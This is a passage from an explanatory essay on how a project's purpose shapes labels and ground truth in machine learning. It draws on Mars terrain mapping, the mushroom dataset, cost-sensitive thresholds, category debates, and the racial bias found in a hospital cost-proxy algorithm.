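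The tin of cat food gets the same label in every project, though a tin with a cat drawn on it would raise the cartoon problem again. Some projects also differ very little in their labels. For example, of the pictures that could occur in both the pet-photo search and the cat flap, only the cat beside a dog is labelled differently.

A one-line description of a project leaves some labels undecided. The library labels a lion "not-cat" because it files lions under their own heading. A library for small children might file all felines together, and it would then label the lion "cat".

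The purpose therefore determines which items count, as with the lion and the statue, and how fine the classes are, since the lion's label depends on whether lions have their own class. It also determines how to label doubtful cases, such as when only a tail shows above the sofa, and which inputs matter at all. If the camera faces the garden, labellers don't need a rule for scenes with sofas.

### How fine the classes should be

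A classifier for the surface of Mars shows why accuracy alone can't settle how many classes to use. Barrett, Balme and colleagues (2020), in *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE*, describe a network that assigns every pixel in photographs taken from orbit to a terrain type. They built it for the landing site of the European rover Rosalind Franklin, where sand ripples and boulder fields could be hazards. The network learned from about 1,500 hand-labelled images, each covering a square 128 metres on a side.

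The team used 14 terrain types and also combined them into five broad groups: bedrock, loose ground, large ripples, small ripples and boulder fields. The network scored 74% on the full list and 92% on the groups. Högberg and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but the Mars team reports them as mean intersection over union, a stricter measure. For each class, this is the number of pixels that both the network and the labellers assigned to the class, divided by the number that either assigned to it. The results are then averaged over the classes.

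Mistaking rough bedrock for smooth bedrock is an error under the full list of classes, but not when both are labelled "bedrock". Barrett and colleagues report that most of the confusion was of this kind, between similar terrains in the same group, so the rise from 74% to 92% doesn't show that five classes are better. Merging every terrain into a single class would raise the score to 100%, but the map would be useless because it wouldn't distinguish between terrains.

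A geologist looking for exposed rock may need only the label "bedrock", while someone planning a route for the rover may also need to know how rough the rock is. Högberg and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which set of labels is right without knowing how it will be used. The use also determines how closely the map has to match the ground, since a map that is too unreliable for placing a single wheel may still be good enough for studying a valley. When the Mars team checked a sample of locations, the network had the exact pixel right at 53% of them and the surrounding area right at 72%, or 88% with the grouped classes.

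A project that starts with fine classes can merge them later, but it can't split coarse ones without going back to the pictures. That is a reason to label finely when the use is uncertain. The drawback is that many of the Martian surfaces shade into one another, so labellers must draw sharp boundaries that don't exist on the ground.

### Where the doubtful cases go

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* page (1987) describes one of the most widely used practice datasets in machine learning, which contains 8,124 hypothetical mushrooms drawn from a field guide's entries for 23 species. The guide classes each species as definitely edible, definitely poisonous, or of unknown edibility and not recommended. The dataset has only two labels because its maker combined "unknown" with "poisonous", and its users can no longer separate them.

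Grouping mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones suits someone deciding what to eat, but not a chemist who wants to know which visible features accompany toxins, since some of the "poisonous" mushrooms may be harmless. A model with a perfect score on this dataset has learned to recognise "poisonous or unknown", even if its users call the output "poisonous". The dataset doesn't record which mushrooms were unknown, and Högberg and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many published results would have differed with all three classes. A successor, the UCI repository's *Secondary Mushroom Dataset*, has 61,069 hypothetical mushrooms from 173 species and also merges the unknown and poisonous classes.

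*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives a formula for deciding where doubtful cases should go when a model gives a probability. The formula follows from choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost.

Let p be the probability that a picture shows a cat. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive, which here means wrongly answering "cat", and let c_FN be the cost of a false negative, wrongly answering "not-cat". Correct answers cost nothing. The answer "cat" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. The answer "not-cat" is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. "Cat" is therefore the cheaper answer when

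(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN.

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and dividing gives the threshold:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the usual default. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so a team can measure them in pounds or in minutes of annoyance. Assuming that correct answers have no cost is also harmless, because Ling and Sheng show that any set of costs can be converted to one where this is true without changing which answer has the lower expected cost.

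In the pet-photo search, a wrong "cat" makes the owner scroll past one irrelevant picture, while a wrong "not-cat" hides a picture the owner wanted. Suppose hiding a wanted picture is four times as bad as showing an irrelevant one. At the cat flap, a wrong "cat" lets a fox into the kitchen, while a wrong "not-cat" leaves the cat outside until the camera takes another picture. Suppose letting the fox in is nine times as bad as leaving the cat outside. The last column gives the answer for a picture with a 0.4 chance of showing a cat.

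| Project | Cost of a wrong "cat" | Cost of a wrong "not-cat" | Threshold | Answer at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet-photo search | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | cat |
| Cat flap | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | not-cat |

In the search, the expected loss is 0.6 for answering "cat" and 1.6 for "not-cat". At the flap, the figures are 5.4 and 0.4. The search therefore labels the picture "cat" and the flap labels it "not-cat", although both use the same probabilities and "not-cat" is more likely to be true. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the commercial example of a bank, which can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

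The formula also explains why a forager should treat a mushroom species as poisonous if no expert will vouch for it. If eating a poisonous mushroom is a thousand times worse than leaving an edible one in the wood, a forager should treat a mushroom as poisonous whenever the chance of poison exceeds 1/1001, or about 0.1%, and the chance for such a species is well above that.

### Moving a threshold and changing the concept

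Moving the threshold can settle a disagreement about which errors matter more, but not one about what the category includes. Suppose a model trained to recognise house cats gives a probability of 0.99 to a tabby in full view, 0.45 to a tail above a sofa, 0.15 to a fox and 0.08 to a lion. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 lets in the tail. But if the team decides that lions count as cats, the threshold would have to go below 0.08, which would also let in the fox. Moving the threshold doesn't change the model's ranking of the fox above the lion. To include lions without foxes, the team has to change the labels and train the model again.

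More information solves only one of the two problems. If somebody walks round the sofa and sees exactly what is there, p becomes 0 or 1. Every threshold between 0 and 1 then gives the same answer, so it no longer matters how bad each kind of mistake would be. More information doesn't settle how to label the lion, because everyone already knows what the animal is, as with Kozyrkov's tiger.

Teams can also put the costs into the training data, which makes the two problems harder to separate afterwards. Ling and Sheng describe a method called MetaCost, which estimates a probability for each training example, relabels the examples according to the threshold, and trains a new model on the result. In the pet-photo search, MetaCost would label a picture "cat" if its estimated probability were 0.3. Another method keeps all the "cat" pictures but only a fraction c_FP/c_FN of the others, which is a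 quarter for the pet-photo search. A model trained on the reduced set can use the ordinary threshold of 0.5.

Elkan proved the formula for changing the proportions but advised against relying on it, at least for the two common families of learning method in his paper, because changing the proportions has little effect on them. He recommended training on the data as they are and then applying the costs to the model's probabilities. If the costs change later, the team only has to change one number. This method needs accurate probabilities. Where they aren't accurate, Ling and Sheng note that a team can still find a good threshold by trying different ones on labelled data, provided that the model ranks the pictures correctly.

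A model's probabilities also depend on which inputs the project will receive. Suppose half the training pictures showed cats and the model gives a new picture a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. At the cat flap, perhaps only one visitor in ten is a cat, so the odds before looking are 1 to 9 instead of even. Multiplying 4 by 1/9 gives odds of 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. Elkan proves the general version of this correction, assuming that cats look the same in both settings and that non-cats do too. That assumption would fit a cat flap poorly, because the non-cats in phone pictures include objects such as birthday cakes, while those at a garden door are mostly foxes and hedgehogs.

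### How people sort cups and trees

Linguists and psychologists have found that the boundaries of people's everyday categories also depend on use. In a study published in 1973, the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of cup-like vessels of different widths and asked them to name each one. As the vessels got wider, more people switched from "cup" to "bowl". When Labov asked them to imagine the same vessels full of mashed potato, they switched at narrower widths.

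The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied categories that exist only because of a goal, such as things to save from a burning house. Children, pets and photograph albums have little else in common. People can still say which members are better examples than others, but in the 1980s Barsalou found that they use a different standard from the one they use for birds or furniture. A typical bird resembles many other birds, whereas the best example of a food to eat on a diet has hardly any calories, even though the average diet food has plenty.

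Even an ordinary category like "tree" has some of this structure. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 trees by how good an example of a tree each one was. Neither group simply gave its highest ratings to the trees most like the others, and the two groups' ratings followed different patterns, with the experts favouring tall trees.

Douglas Medin and colleagues published the most useful of these studies for labelling in 1997, on Chicago-area experts who worked with trees in different ways. Taxonomists and park maintenance workers sorted trees mostly by kind, though they gave different weight to features of the trees' form. Landscape workers sorted them by their use in a garden or street. The researchers then asked the experts other kinds of questions, such as which other trees would share a property found in one tree. For these,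 the landscape workers reasoned from botanical kinds, as the other experts did, rather than from their groups based on use.

So the same people used different categories for planting and for prediction. Solomon, Medin and Lynch (1999) argue more generally in *Concepts Do More Than Categorize* that sorting things is only one of several uses of concepts. A dataset labelled with the landscapers' planting categories would be excellent for choosing a street tree but poor for predicting which trees a new disease will kill.

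### Whether a whale is a fish

In *Disguised Queries* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, imagines a factory where a worker sorts objects into two bins. "Bleggs" are blue, furry and egg-shaped, and "rubes" are smooth red cubes. The factory wants the metal inside them. About 98% of bleggs contain vanadium, but the other 2% contain palladium, as rubes do. Nearly all bleggs also glow faintly in the dark, including the ones with palladium.

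Someone choosing a bin for a blue furry egg with palladium inside should treat it as a rube, but someone guessing whether it glows should treat it as a blegg. Yudkowsky concludes that "Is it a blegg?" stands in for some other question, which varies with the occasion. Once the worker knows the metal and has switched off the lights to see whether the object glows, asking what it really is reveals nothing more. Datasets for the two jobs would need opposite labels for that egg.

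In "The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories" (2014), the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander imagines that King Solomon has a Ministry of Dag for sea creatures and a Ministry of Behemah for land animals. Whales belong under the Ministry of Dag because it has the boats, and it would be no use telling Solomon that they are mammals. A reader defending the essay in the online discussion *Are some categories ("whales as mammals") more useful than others* adds that Solomon would have gained nothing from a Ministry of Mammals. The reader also says that Alexander does not consider categories arbitrary, and that some are more useful than others, but a category that is useful for one purpose may not be useful for another.

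Zack M. Davis, another essayist in the same online community, replied that this still overstates the role of purpose. People's interests may determine which features they attend to, but whether those features occur together is a fact about the world. If "cat" covers equal numbers of 4-kilogram house cats and 190-kilogram lions, the best estimate of a cat's weight from the word alone is 97 kilograms, which is far from the weight of either animal. Anyone who uses the wide category but still predicts 4 kilograms for a house cat is relying on the narrow category without naming it. In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021), Davis argues that grouping animals by descent also reflects facts about the world. Relatives inherit many traits together, so knowing that a whale is a mammal supports predictions about its lungs, its milk and many traits that nobody has yet examined.

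Davis also distinguishes two ways a purpose can influence a category. A mapmaker may leave mountains off a political map because its users don't need them. But if a mapmaker leaves Everest off a map of mountains because a relative died there, its users will have false beliefs about the mountains.

The philosopher of science John Dupré accepts that the world constrains how we can classify things, but denies that science supplies the only good classification. In *Are Whales Fish?*, he points out that "fish" is hardly a scientific category. A shark and a salmon are barely more closely related to each other than either is to a lamprey, and some tuna keep their bodies up to 20 degrees warmer than the water, though dictionaries define fish as cold-blooded. "Any aquatic vertebrate" would be a reasonable everyday meaning, and it would make whales both mammals and fish. Dupré used to say that whales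 are therefore fish, but now concedes that they aren't, because educated speakers of English refuse to call them that. In his view, everyday categories can be as objective as biological ones, and differ from them only in what motivates them.

Dupré also mentions a nineteenth-century New York court case over whether a tax on fish oil applied to whale oil. Whale anatomy alone could not settle what the tax was meant to cover.

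Davis's point limits every labelling project, because a purpose can only choose among resemblances that already exist. If a team labelled a picture "cat" whenever the photographer was born on a Tuesday, a network could memorise the training set but would do no better than chance on new pictures. Some purposes should also have no influence on labels. A manufacturer whose cat flap lets in foxes could raise its measured accuracy by relabelling the foxes in its test set as cats, but the flap would still let foxes in.

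The mushroom dataset is more like that case than it appears. Avoiding untested mushrooms is good policy, but labelling them poisonous records the policy as if it were a fact about the mushrooms, and later users cannot tell that it was a policy.

### Does "cat" change its meaning?

A critic could say that none of this concerns the word "cat". A house cat on a zoo path is a cat, and so is one standing beside a dog. On this view, the alarm's designers need to know whether a dangerous animal is loose, the flap's designers need to know whether the door should open, and both have chosen misleading names for the answers.

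This is largely right as a point about language, and it leads to the good advice that the flap's labels should be "open" and "keep shut". But a labeller who receives only the word "cat" still has to guess which question the labels are meant to answer. Even with better names, the labels depend on the project's purpose, because the purpose determines which question to ask.

The ordinary meaning of "cat" is also less settled than the critic needs it to be. People point at a statue and say "look, a cat", and nobody corrects them. Zoologists call the lion a big cat, but someone who advertises for a lost cat means a house cat. The meaning of "fish" is similarly open. The AI researcher Nate Soares, whom Davis quotes in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, sides with the child who points at a whale and calls it a fish. Definitions don't remove the problem, because they mainly help people find the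 group of things being discussed. In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008), Yudkowsky treats "feathered flying things" as an acceptable definition of birds, even though penguins don't fly, because it leads the listener to the right group of animals. A labeller who has to decide whether a penguin counts as a bird needs more guidance than that definition gives.

### Labelling the facts first

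The other main objection, a practical one, is that labellers could record neutral facts now and each project could apply its purpose later. For the seven pictures, three facts are enough: the kind of animal shown, whether it is a living animal, a statue or a drawing, and whether another animal is present. Each project then needs only a rule for turning these facts into its own labels.

| Project | Answer "cat" when the picture shows |
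|---|---|
| Pet-photo search | a living house cat |
| Cat flap | a living house cat and no other animal |
| Zoo escape alarm | a living big cat |
| Illustration sorter | a house cat, whether living, carved or drawn |

These rules reproduce every answer in the earlier table, so one round of labelling can serve all four projects. The Mars team could likewise group its 14 terrain types because it had recorded them separately, and Elkan's advice to apply costs after training follows the same logic. If the mushroom dataset had kept its third label, foragers could have merged it with "poisonous", and the chemist could have left it out.

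But the three facts are neutral only among these four projects, because they were chosen to suit those projects' needs. An animal shelter that wants to find injured cats would have to send labellers back to the pictures. Nobody can record every fact about a picture, so choosing which ones to record means guessing at future uses.

Each fact also has borderline cases. The pet-photo search should reject a photorealistic picture of a cat that no camera took, because it isn't a photograph of a living animal, but the same picture might be good material for training the flap. Scientific measurements have borderline cases too. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars, in which a crater counted as fresh only if there were images of its site from before and after the impact. Some fresh craters probably missed the label because no earlier image existed.

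The plan assumes that applying a rule to the facts labellers record gives the same verdicts as asking labellers about the rule directly. An experiment on factual and rule-based labels has tested this assumption. Recording extra facts also costs money. Recording three facts for each of 10,000 pictures takes 30,000 judgements instead of 10,000, and a team that will only ever build a pet-photo search has no use for the answers about dogs.

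## Where the right answers come from

Someone or something has to supply the facts a team decides to record. The team then treats the answers as its ground truth, a term that suggests direct observation.

### From the field to the photograph

In remote sensing, the study of the Earth from aircraft and satellites, an analyst might conclude from an image that a field was growing wheat, and a colleague would walk into the field to check. People in remote sensing have used the phrase "ground truth" since the 1960s. Högberg and colleagues quote a definition from a 2021 article by Woodhouse, "information obtained by direct measurement at ground level", as opposed to an interpretation of data gathered from a distance. The check is useful because it doesn't depend on the image. Haze may make barley look like wheat from above, but a person standing in the field can still see that it's barley.

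As the phrase spread to computer science, psychology and economics, it lost its connection with the ground. A broader definition in the same article covers any data that people consider accurate and use to calibrate a model, as long as the data come from observing a real system, not from a simulation. Kang (2023), whom Högberg and colleagues also cite, thinks the phrase basically means information that developers assume to be true in machine learning. Woodhouse would like everyone to abandon the phrase.

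A person labelling photographs usually sees only the photograph. If a tail is hidden behind a sofa, the labeller can't check where it is. The model works from the same pixels, so comparing its answers with the labeller's won't reveal what the photograph doesn't show.

### Four sources of labels

Högberg and colleagues distinguish four sources of ground truth: direct measurement, expert interpretation, agreement among a crowd, and synthetic data. A company that makes cat flaps could use any of them to label pictures from its garden cameras.

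| Source | How the company gets its labels | A choice that affects the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | A reader beside the flap detects the microchip under a cat's skin | Cats without a chip become "not-cat" |
| Expert interpretation | A vet looks at each picture | Which vet, and how long the vet spends on each picture |
| Crowd consensus | Five strangers vote on each picture | How many votes a picture needs |
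| Synthetic data | A graphics program draws animals on a doorstep | Which breeds, weather and light the program draws |

Even when labels come from direct measurement, which appears to leave the least room for judgement, people choose the instrument, where to put it, when to run it, and how to turn its readings into labels. In the catalogue of "fresh" craters on Mars, two craters can look identical and have opposite labels because a spacecraft happened to photograph only one of the sites before the impact. A model that sees only the later image can't learn the difference. Finding older images would change some of the labels, even though the craters themselves would be the same.

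Some choices also long outlast the reasons for them. In the 1990s the makers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shrank its images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers were limited. That cut each digit from 16,384 numbers to 784. Researchers have since trained thousands of classifiers that accept only the smaller size, so anyone with a higher-resolution scan has to shrink it first. Högberg and colleagues also cite a public collection of MRI scans whose undocumented processing had made the task artificially easy. Performance fell by 47% when researchers applied a model to newly collected scans.

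In the paper's example of expert labelling, neurologists spent hours painting areas on images of brain slices. Developers then treated the painted areas as the correct answers for a program that divides brain scans into regions. Teams often assume that such experts are oracles, who are always right, or sensors, which register what is there as a thermometer does. Neither assumption fits radiologists, who disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier readings. Teams also have to choose whose experts to use, and some prefer labels from elite hospitals. People may keep using a dataset despite its weaknesses. Researchers working on personalised cancer immunotherapy, for example, kept using a benchmark whose accuracy was in dispute because it was the only working one they had.

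ImageNet has the best-known crowd labels. Its makers paid about 49,000 people in 167 countries to confirm whether a picture showed a given thing, and kept the pictures on which enough of them agreed. The workers could confirm or reject a category but did not choose the list of categories. The pictures came from Flickr and other websites in the 2000s, so they are a convenience sample of what people who posted there liked to photograph. When Recht and colleagues repeated the collection process in 2019, they found that changing how they sampled the pictures could alter models' measured accuracy a lot, even when the source and the other steps stayed the same. Keeping only pictures with high agreement tends to discard the ones that people find hard, so a test made from the rest will be easier than labelling pictures in general.

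Labels for synthetic data can be certain. Researchers have inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans to test how well people and networks detect them, and they know where each nodule is because they put it there. The uncertainty is instead about the image, since an artificial nodule may be easier or harder to find than a real one. Under Woodhouse's broader definition, these labels would not count as ground truth, because it excludes simulations. Other projects generate variations on real medical images and add them to the training set. Nobody knows in advance what those variations show, so experts have to label them, with the same disagreements as before.

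### Whether a constructed label can be true

Högberg and colleagues conclude that people construct every ground truth and could have constructed a different one for the same task. The dataset depends on decisions about where and when to observe, which features to record, who defines the labels and who applies them.

They build on research by Florian Jaton, who studies how computer scientists work. For a 2017 article, "We get the algorithms of our ground truths", Jaton followed a group designing a program for saliency detection, which means finding the parts of an image that draw the eye. He found that the group first had to create the problem, by assembling a dataset that fixed what the program would receive and which outputs would count as correct. The textbook account, by contrast, treats the problem as already there for the algorithm to solve. On his account, people build ground truths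 during a project to fit its task.

Högberg and colleagues answer several possible objections. They argue that anyone who retraces the steps that produced a dataset will find places where another choice would have led to different labels, which counts against treating datasets as simply the best available record of natural facts. They also point out how much labellers vary, in reply to anyone who trusts experts or crowds as neutral instruments. More data, or more kinds of data, could improve a model's performance across different settings, but they say it can't remove the choices. They agree that documenting all this takes work and that building extra datasets costs money, but they weigh this against the consequences of overestimating a model and using it where it doesn't fit.

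The reply about experts is convincing, and so is the one about more data, since somebody has to choose which data to add. The reply about natural facts proves less than the paper's title implies, with its contrast between "a human construction" and "an objective truth". A dataset that could have been different may still record facts. Jaton makes a similar jump in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, a 2024 essay for Issues in Science and Technology. The essay concludes that these datasets are "limited and arbitrary" because people deliberately construct them, but that premise only shows that they are limited.

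The measured height of a mountain depends on where surveyors set zero, usually mean sea level, and whether they count the snow on top. Once they have made those choices, the mountain determines the answer, and a surveyor can get it wrong. Similarly, the makers of the crater catalogue chose what "fresh" would mean, but a cataloguer who listed a crater as fresh without an earlier image of the site would have made a mistake.

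"Arbitrary" might mean only that alternatives existed, which is true of every measurement and isn't a criticism. If it means that nobody had a reason to prefer one alternative, it is often false. For example, a cat-flap company has a good reason to label a fox "not-cat". Högberg and colleagues also need this distinction because they want teams to make better ground truths, and no ground truth could be better than another if all were arbitrary in this second sense.

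Their practical advice doesn't depend on the stronger claim. They propose the term "situated reliability" to mean that a model is reliable only in a given context. They ask teams to document their choices and state the conditions under which a dataset is suitable. Even a complete list of choices doesn't show whether a team chose well. They also ask teams to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare a model's scores on each. If the scores hardly change, the choice between those versions mattered little for that model. If the scores change a lot, readers learn little from a single accuracy figure unless they know which version produced it.

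### Labelling as measurement

Social scientists have long had to measure things that no instrument detects, such as democracy or depression, and have worked out ways to check the results. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, apply these methods to labelling, using a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They divide measurement into four stages, which for the cat flap might go like this:

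1. Systematisation gives the concept an explicit definition. "An animal that may come in" becomes "a living house cat with no other animal in view".
2. Operationalisation turns the definition into a procedure, including the camera, the question on the labeller's screen and the answers on offer.
3. Application is the labelling itself.
4. Interrogation checks whether the labels are reliable and valid.

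A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures the concept it is meant to capture. The microchip reader labels a neighbour's unchipped cat "not-cat" every time, so it is reliable here but not valid as a measure of whether the animal is a cat.

Most labelling teams rely on agreement between labellers, which is one form of reliability. It is easy to calculate and doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but labellers can agree because they have all misunderstood the concept in the same way. Test-retest reliability, which compares a labeller's answers with their own later answers, is much rarer. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers that found only 56 reporting it. When they raised it in an interview, one researcher said of checking one's own work, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

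Improving agreement between labellers can also make labels less valid. One interviewee was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as references to a woman wanting sex. Witnesses and lawyers kept interrupting each other, so it was unclear whether to count a broken-up exchange once or three times. The team switched to labelling longer passages, expecting this to improve agreement. But each passage then counted only once, however often a stereotype came up in it, and hearing something five times probably affects a jury more than hearing it once.

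Harvey and colleagues describe several kinds of validity. The last column shows how the cat-flap company could check each one.

| Kind of validity | Question | A check for the cat flap |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look right? | Someone looks through 50 labelled pictures |
| Content | Does the definition cover the whole concept? | Ask what happens when a cat arrives with a mouse in its mouth |
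| Convergent | Do the labels match other valid measures of related things? | Compare them with the microchip reader for cats known to have chips |
| Predictive | Do the labels predict what they ought to predict? | See whether owners are content with the animals that the labels would admit |
| Discriminant | Do the labels track something they should not? | See whether they depend on which labeller had the night shift |

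Nearly all the interviewees had looked through some labels to see whether they seemed right, but had not documented these checks. None reported testing discriminant validity, that is, whether the data also measured something it wasn't meant to. Such tests can reveal problems. In some widely used collections of language examples, researchers found that a model could identify which worker had written an example, so the data carried information about the workers as well as about language.

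A bad label can also have several causes, and Harvey and colleagues recommend finding the cause before trying a fix. Retraining the labeller helps if the labeller ignored an instruction, but not if the instructions don't cover tigers or the picture is too dark to make out. The label may also depend on the labeller's own values, or the wrong kind of labeller may have supplied it, as when a program answers a question about what people prefer.

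Some interviewees thought labels were valid if they could be used to build an accurate model. If "accurate" means that the model predicts the same kind of label, this is the weakest of the tests, because it shows only that the labels follow a pattern, which a model can learn extremely well even when the labels are bad measurements.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

That happened with an algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It learned from a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of what the people running a project care about. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the algorithm's inputs, outputs and label, along with patients' later health, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Outsiders can rarely do this with a commercial product. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people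 in the United States each year.

The extra care came from a programme with its own nurses and additional appointments, so places were scarce. The bias arose as follows:

1. The hospital wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can observe that benefit in advance, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.
2. A patient's need for care isn't a single number in a database, but the cost of the patient's care is. The developers therefore used total medical spending over the year as the label.
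3. The model learned to predict this spending from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs. Race was not an input.
4. With the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients.
5. A model that predicts spending accurately therefore gives lower scores to Black patients than to equally sick White patients.
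6. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify.

A more accurate model would not help. Suppose, to simplify, that care costs $2,000 a year per chronic illness in one group and $1,500 in another. A patient with four illnesses then costs $8,000 in the first group and $6,000 in the second. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $7,000, even a model that predicts both costs exactly will lead it to accept the first patient and reject the second, who is just as ill.

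The real algorithm came close to this. The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with the same score went on to have similar costs whatever their race. Average costs at the median score were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% they were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the model against its own label would have found little sign of bias. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

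All these patients had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may find it harder to arrange transport, time off work or child care, and that discrimination and mistrust of doctors also reduce the care that Black patients receive. Stoyanovich and Wood, in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, reprint the study for their students with a comment by Kusner and Loftus (2020), who point out that treatment people can't get is by definition cheaper. When a patient missed an appointment, the cost used as that patient's label was therefore lower.

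To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year, which could not have been available to any model when it calculated the scores.

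The researchers also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest. The middle columns give that group's share of all costs and all active chronic illnesses among the patients held back for testing.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
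| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the quantity it was trained to predict, but none did badly on the others. The proportion of Black patients, however, nearly doubled between the top row and the bottom one. A team that compared only the first two figures in each row might have thought the choice of label mattered little.

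Doctors corrected only a little of this. The hospital referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who could consider enrolling them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the Black share to 29.2%.

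The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, but kept the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

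Whether cost is the right label depends on what the prediction is for. An insurer planning next year's budget should predict cost. The programme was partly meant to save money, and a Society of Actuaries review of ten such algorithms measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The number of chronic illnesses is also a proxy, since a patient who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, and the sickest patients are not necessarily the ones whom extra nursing helps most. The laboratory results strengthen the case against the cost label because they don't depend on a doctor having recorded a diagnosis, though somebody must have done the test.

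Cost had good predictive validity for some purposes but lacked discriminant validity, because it also tracked access to care. No labeller had made a mistake, since the bills were real and the database recorded them correctly.

### When more information makes predictions worse

When a label is a systematically biased proxy, an extra input can improve a model's predictions of the proxy while making its predictions of the real outcome worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Developers run this risk when they give a model every available input, as they often do on the theory that it will ignore whatever doesn't help.

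The main example is a model that helps judges assess whether someone will commit another crime. Its label is a later arrest, because nobody has a record of every crime. Suppose police arrest someone for half of all offences in a heavily policed district but only a quarter elsewhere, and that people on file in both places commit six offences on average. If one person from each place has been arrested twice, that suggests four past offences in the heavily policed district and eight elsewhere. Suppose also that each person's future offending falls halfway between their own past offending and the average.

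| | Heavily policed district | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Past offences | 4 | 8 |
| Expected future offences | 5 | 7 |
| Expected future arrests | 2.5 | 1.75 |

A model given the district will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, even though that person is likely to commit fewer crimes. Without the district, it would give both people the same score, which is also inaccurate but doesn't rank them in the wrong order.

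Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition under which leaving out an input improves a model's predictions. Let Y be the real outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs already in the model and Z the input under consideration. Suppose that, among cases with the same X, Z tends to rise with Y′ but fall with Y, or the reverse. Then leaving Z out reduces the mean squared error in predicting Y, provided Z affects the model's prediction linearly. The same is true if Z has no average relationship with Y. But if the proxy differs from the real outcome only by independent random noise, extra inputs generally help, as usually advised.

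A team can check how Z relates to the proxy, but seldom how it relates to an outcome that nobody has recorded. In a study of 25,918 felony arrests in one US county, the researchers had no record of all future crimes, so they simulated them under a range of assumptions. The model without location did better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than others of the same age and with the same number of past arrests, and the model with location did better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The researchers could not tell from the data alone which was true.

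Medical records can settle the question better because they show which illnesses patients later developed. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues re-examined the cost algorithm using synthetic data, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out demographic details and past spending. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the next year, and more Black patients. Past spending predicts future spending very well, partly because someone who has trouble getting care this year will probably have trouble next year.

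Where a better label exists, choosing it is a more direct remedy. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to compare candidate labels before training the final model. It uses the term "performance-invariant bias" for cases like the cost algorithm, where a model is equally accurate for two groups but the label means something different in each. The method trains a small network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, and uses the network's progress to estimate how much data it would need for each group. If the estimates differ between groups for patients with the same label, the label may be picking out different kinds of people.

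They tried this on 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. Among patients labelled high-risk by total cost, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.4. With chronic illnesses as the label, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This agrees with the earlier study, but the method can only warn of a problem, because a label that was equally wrong for both groups could pass.

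### Learning from patients' reports of pain

In the United States, Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than White patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from something inside it that the grade doesn't measure. Doctors developed the standard scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, decades ago in White British populations.

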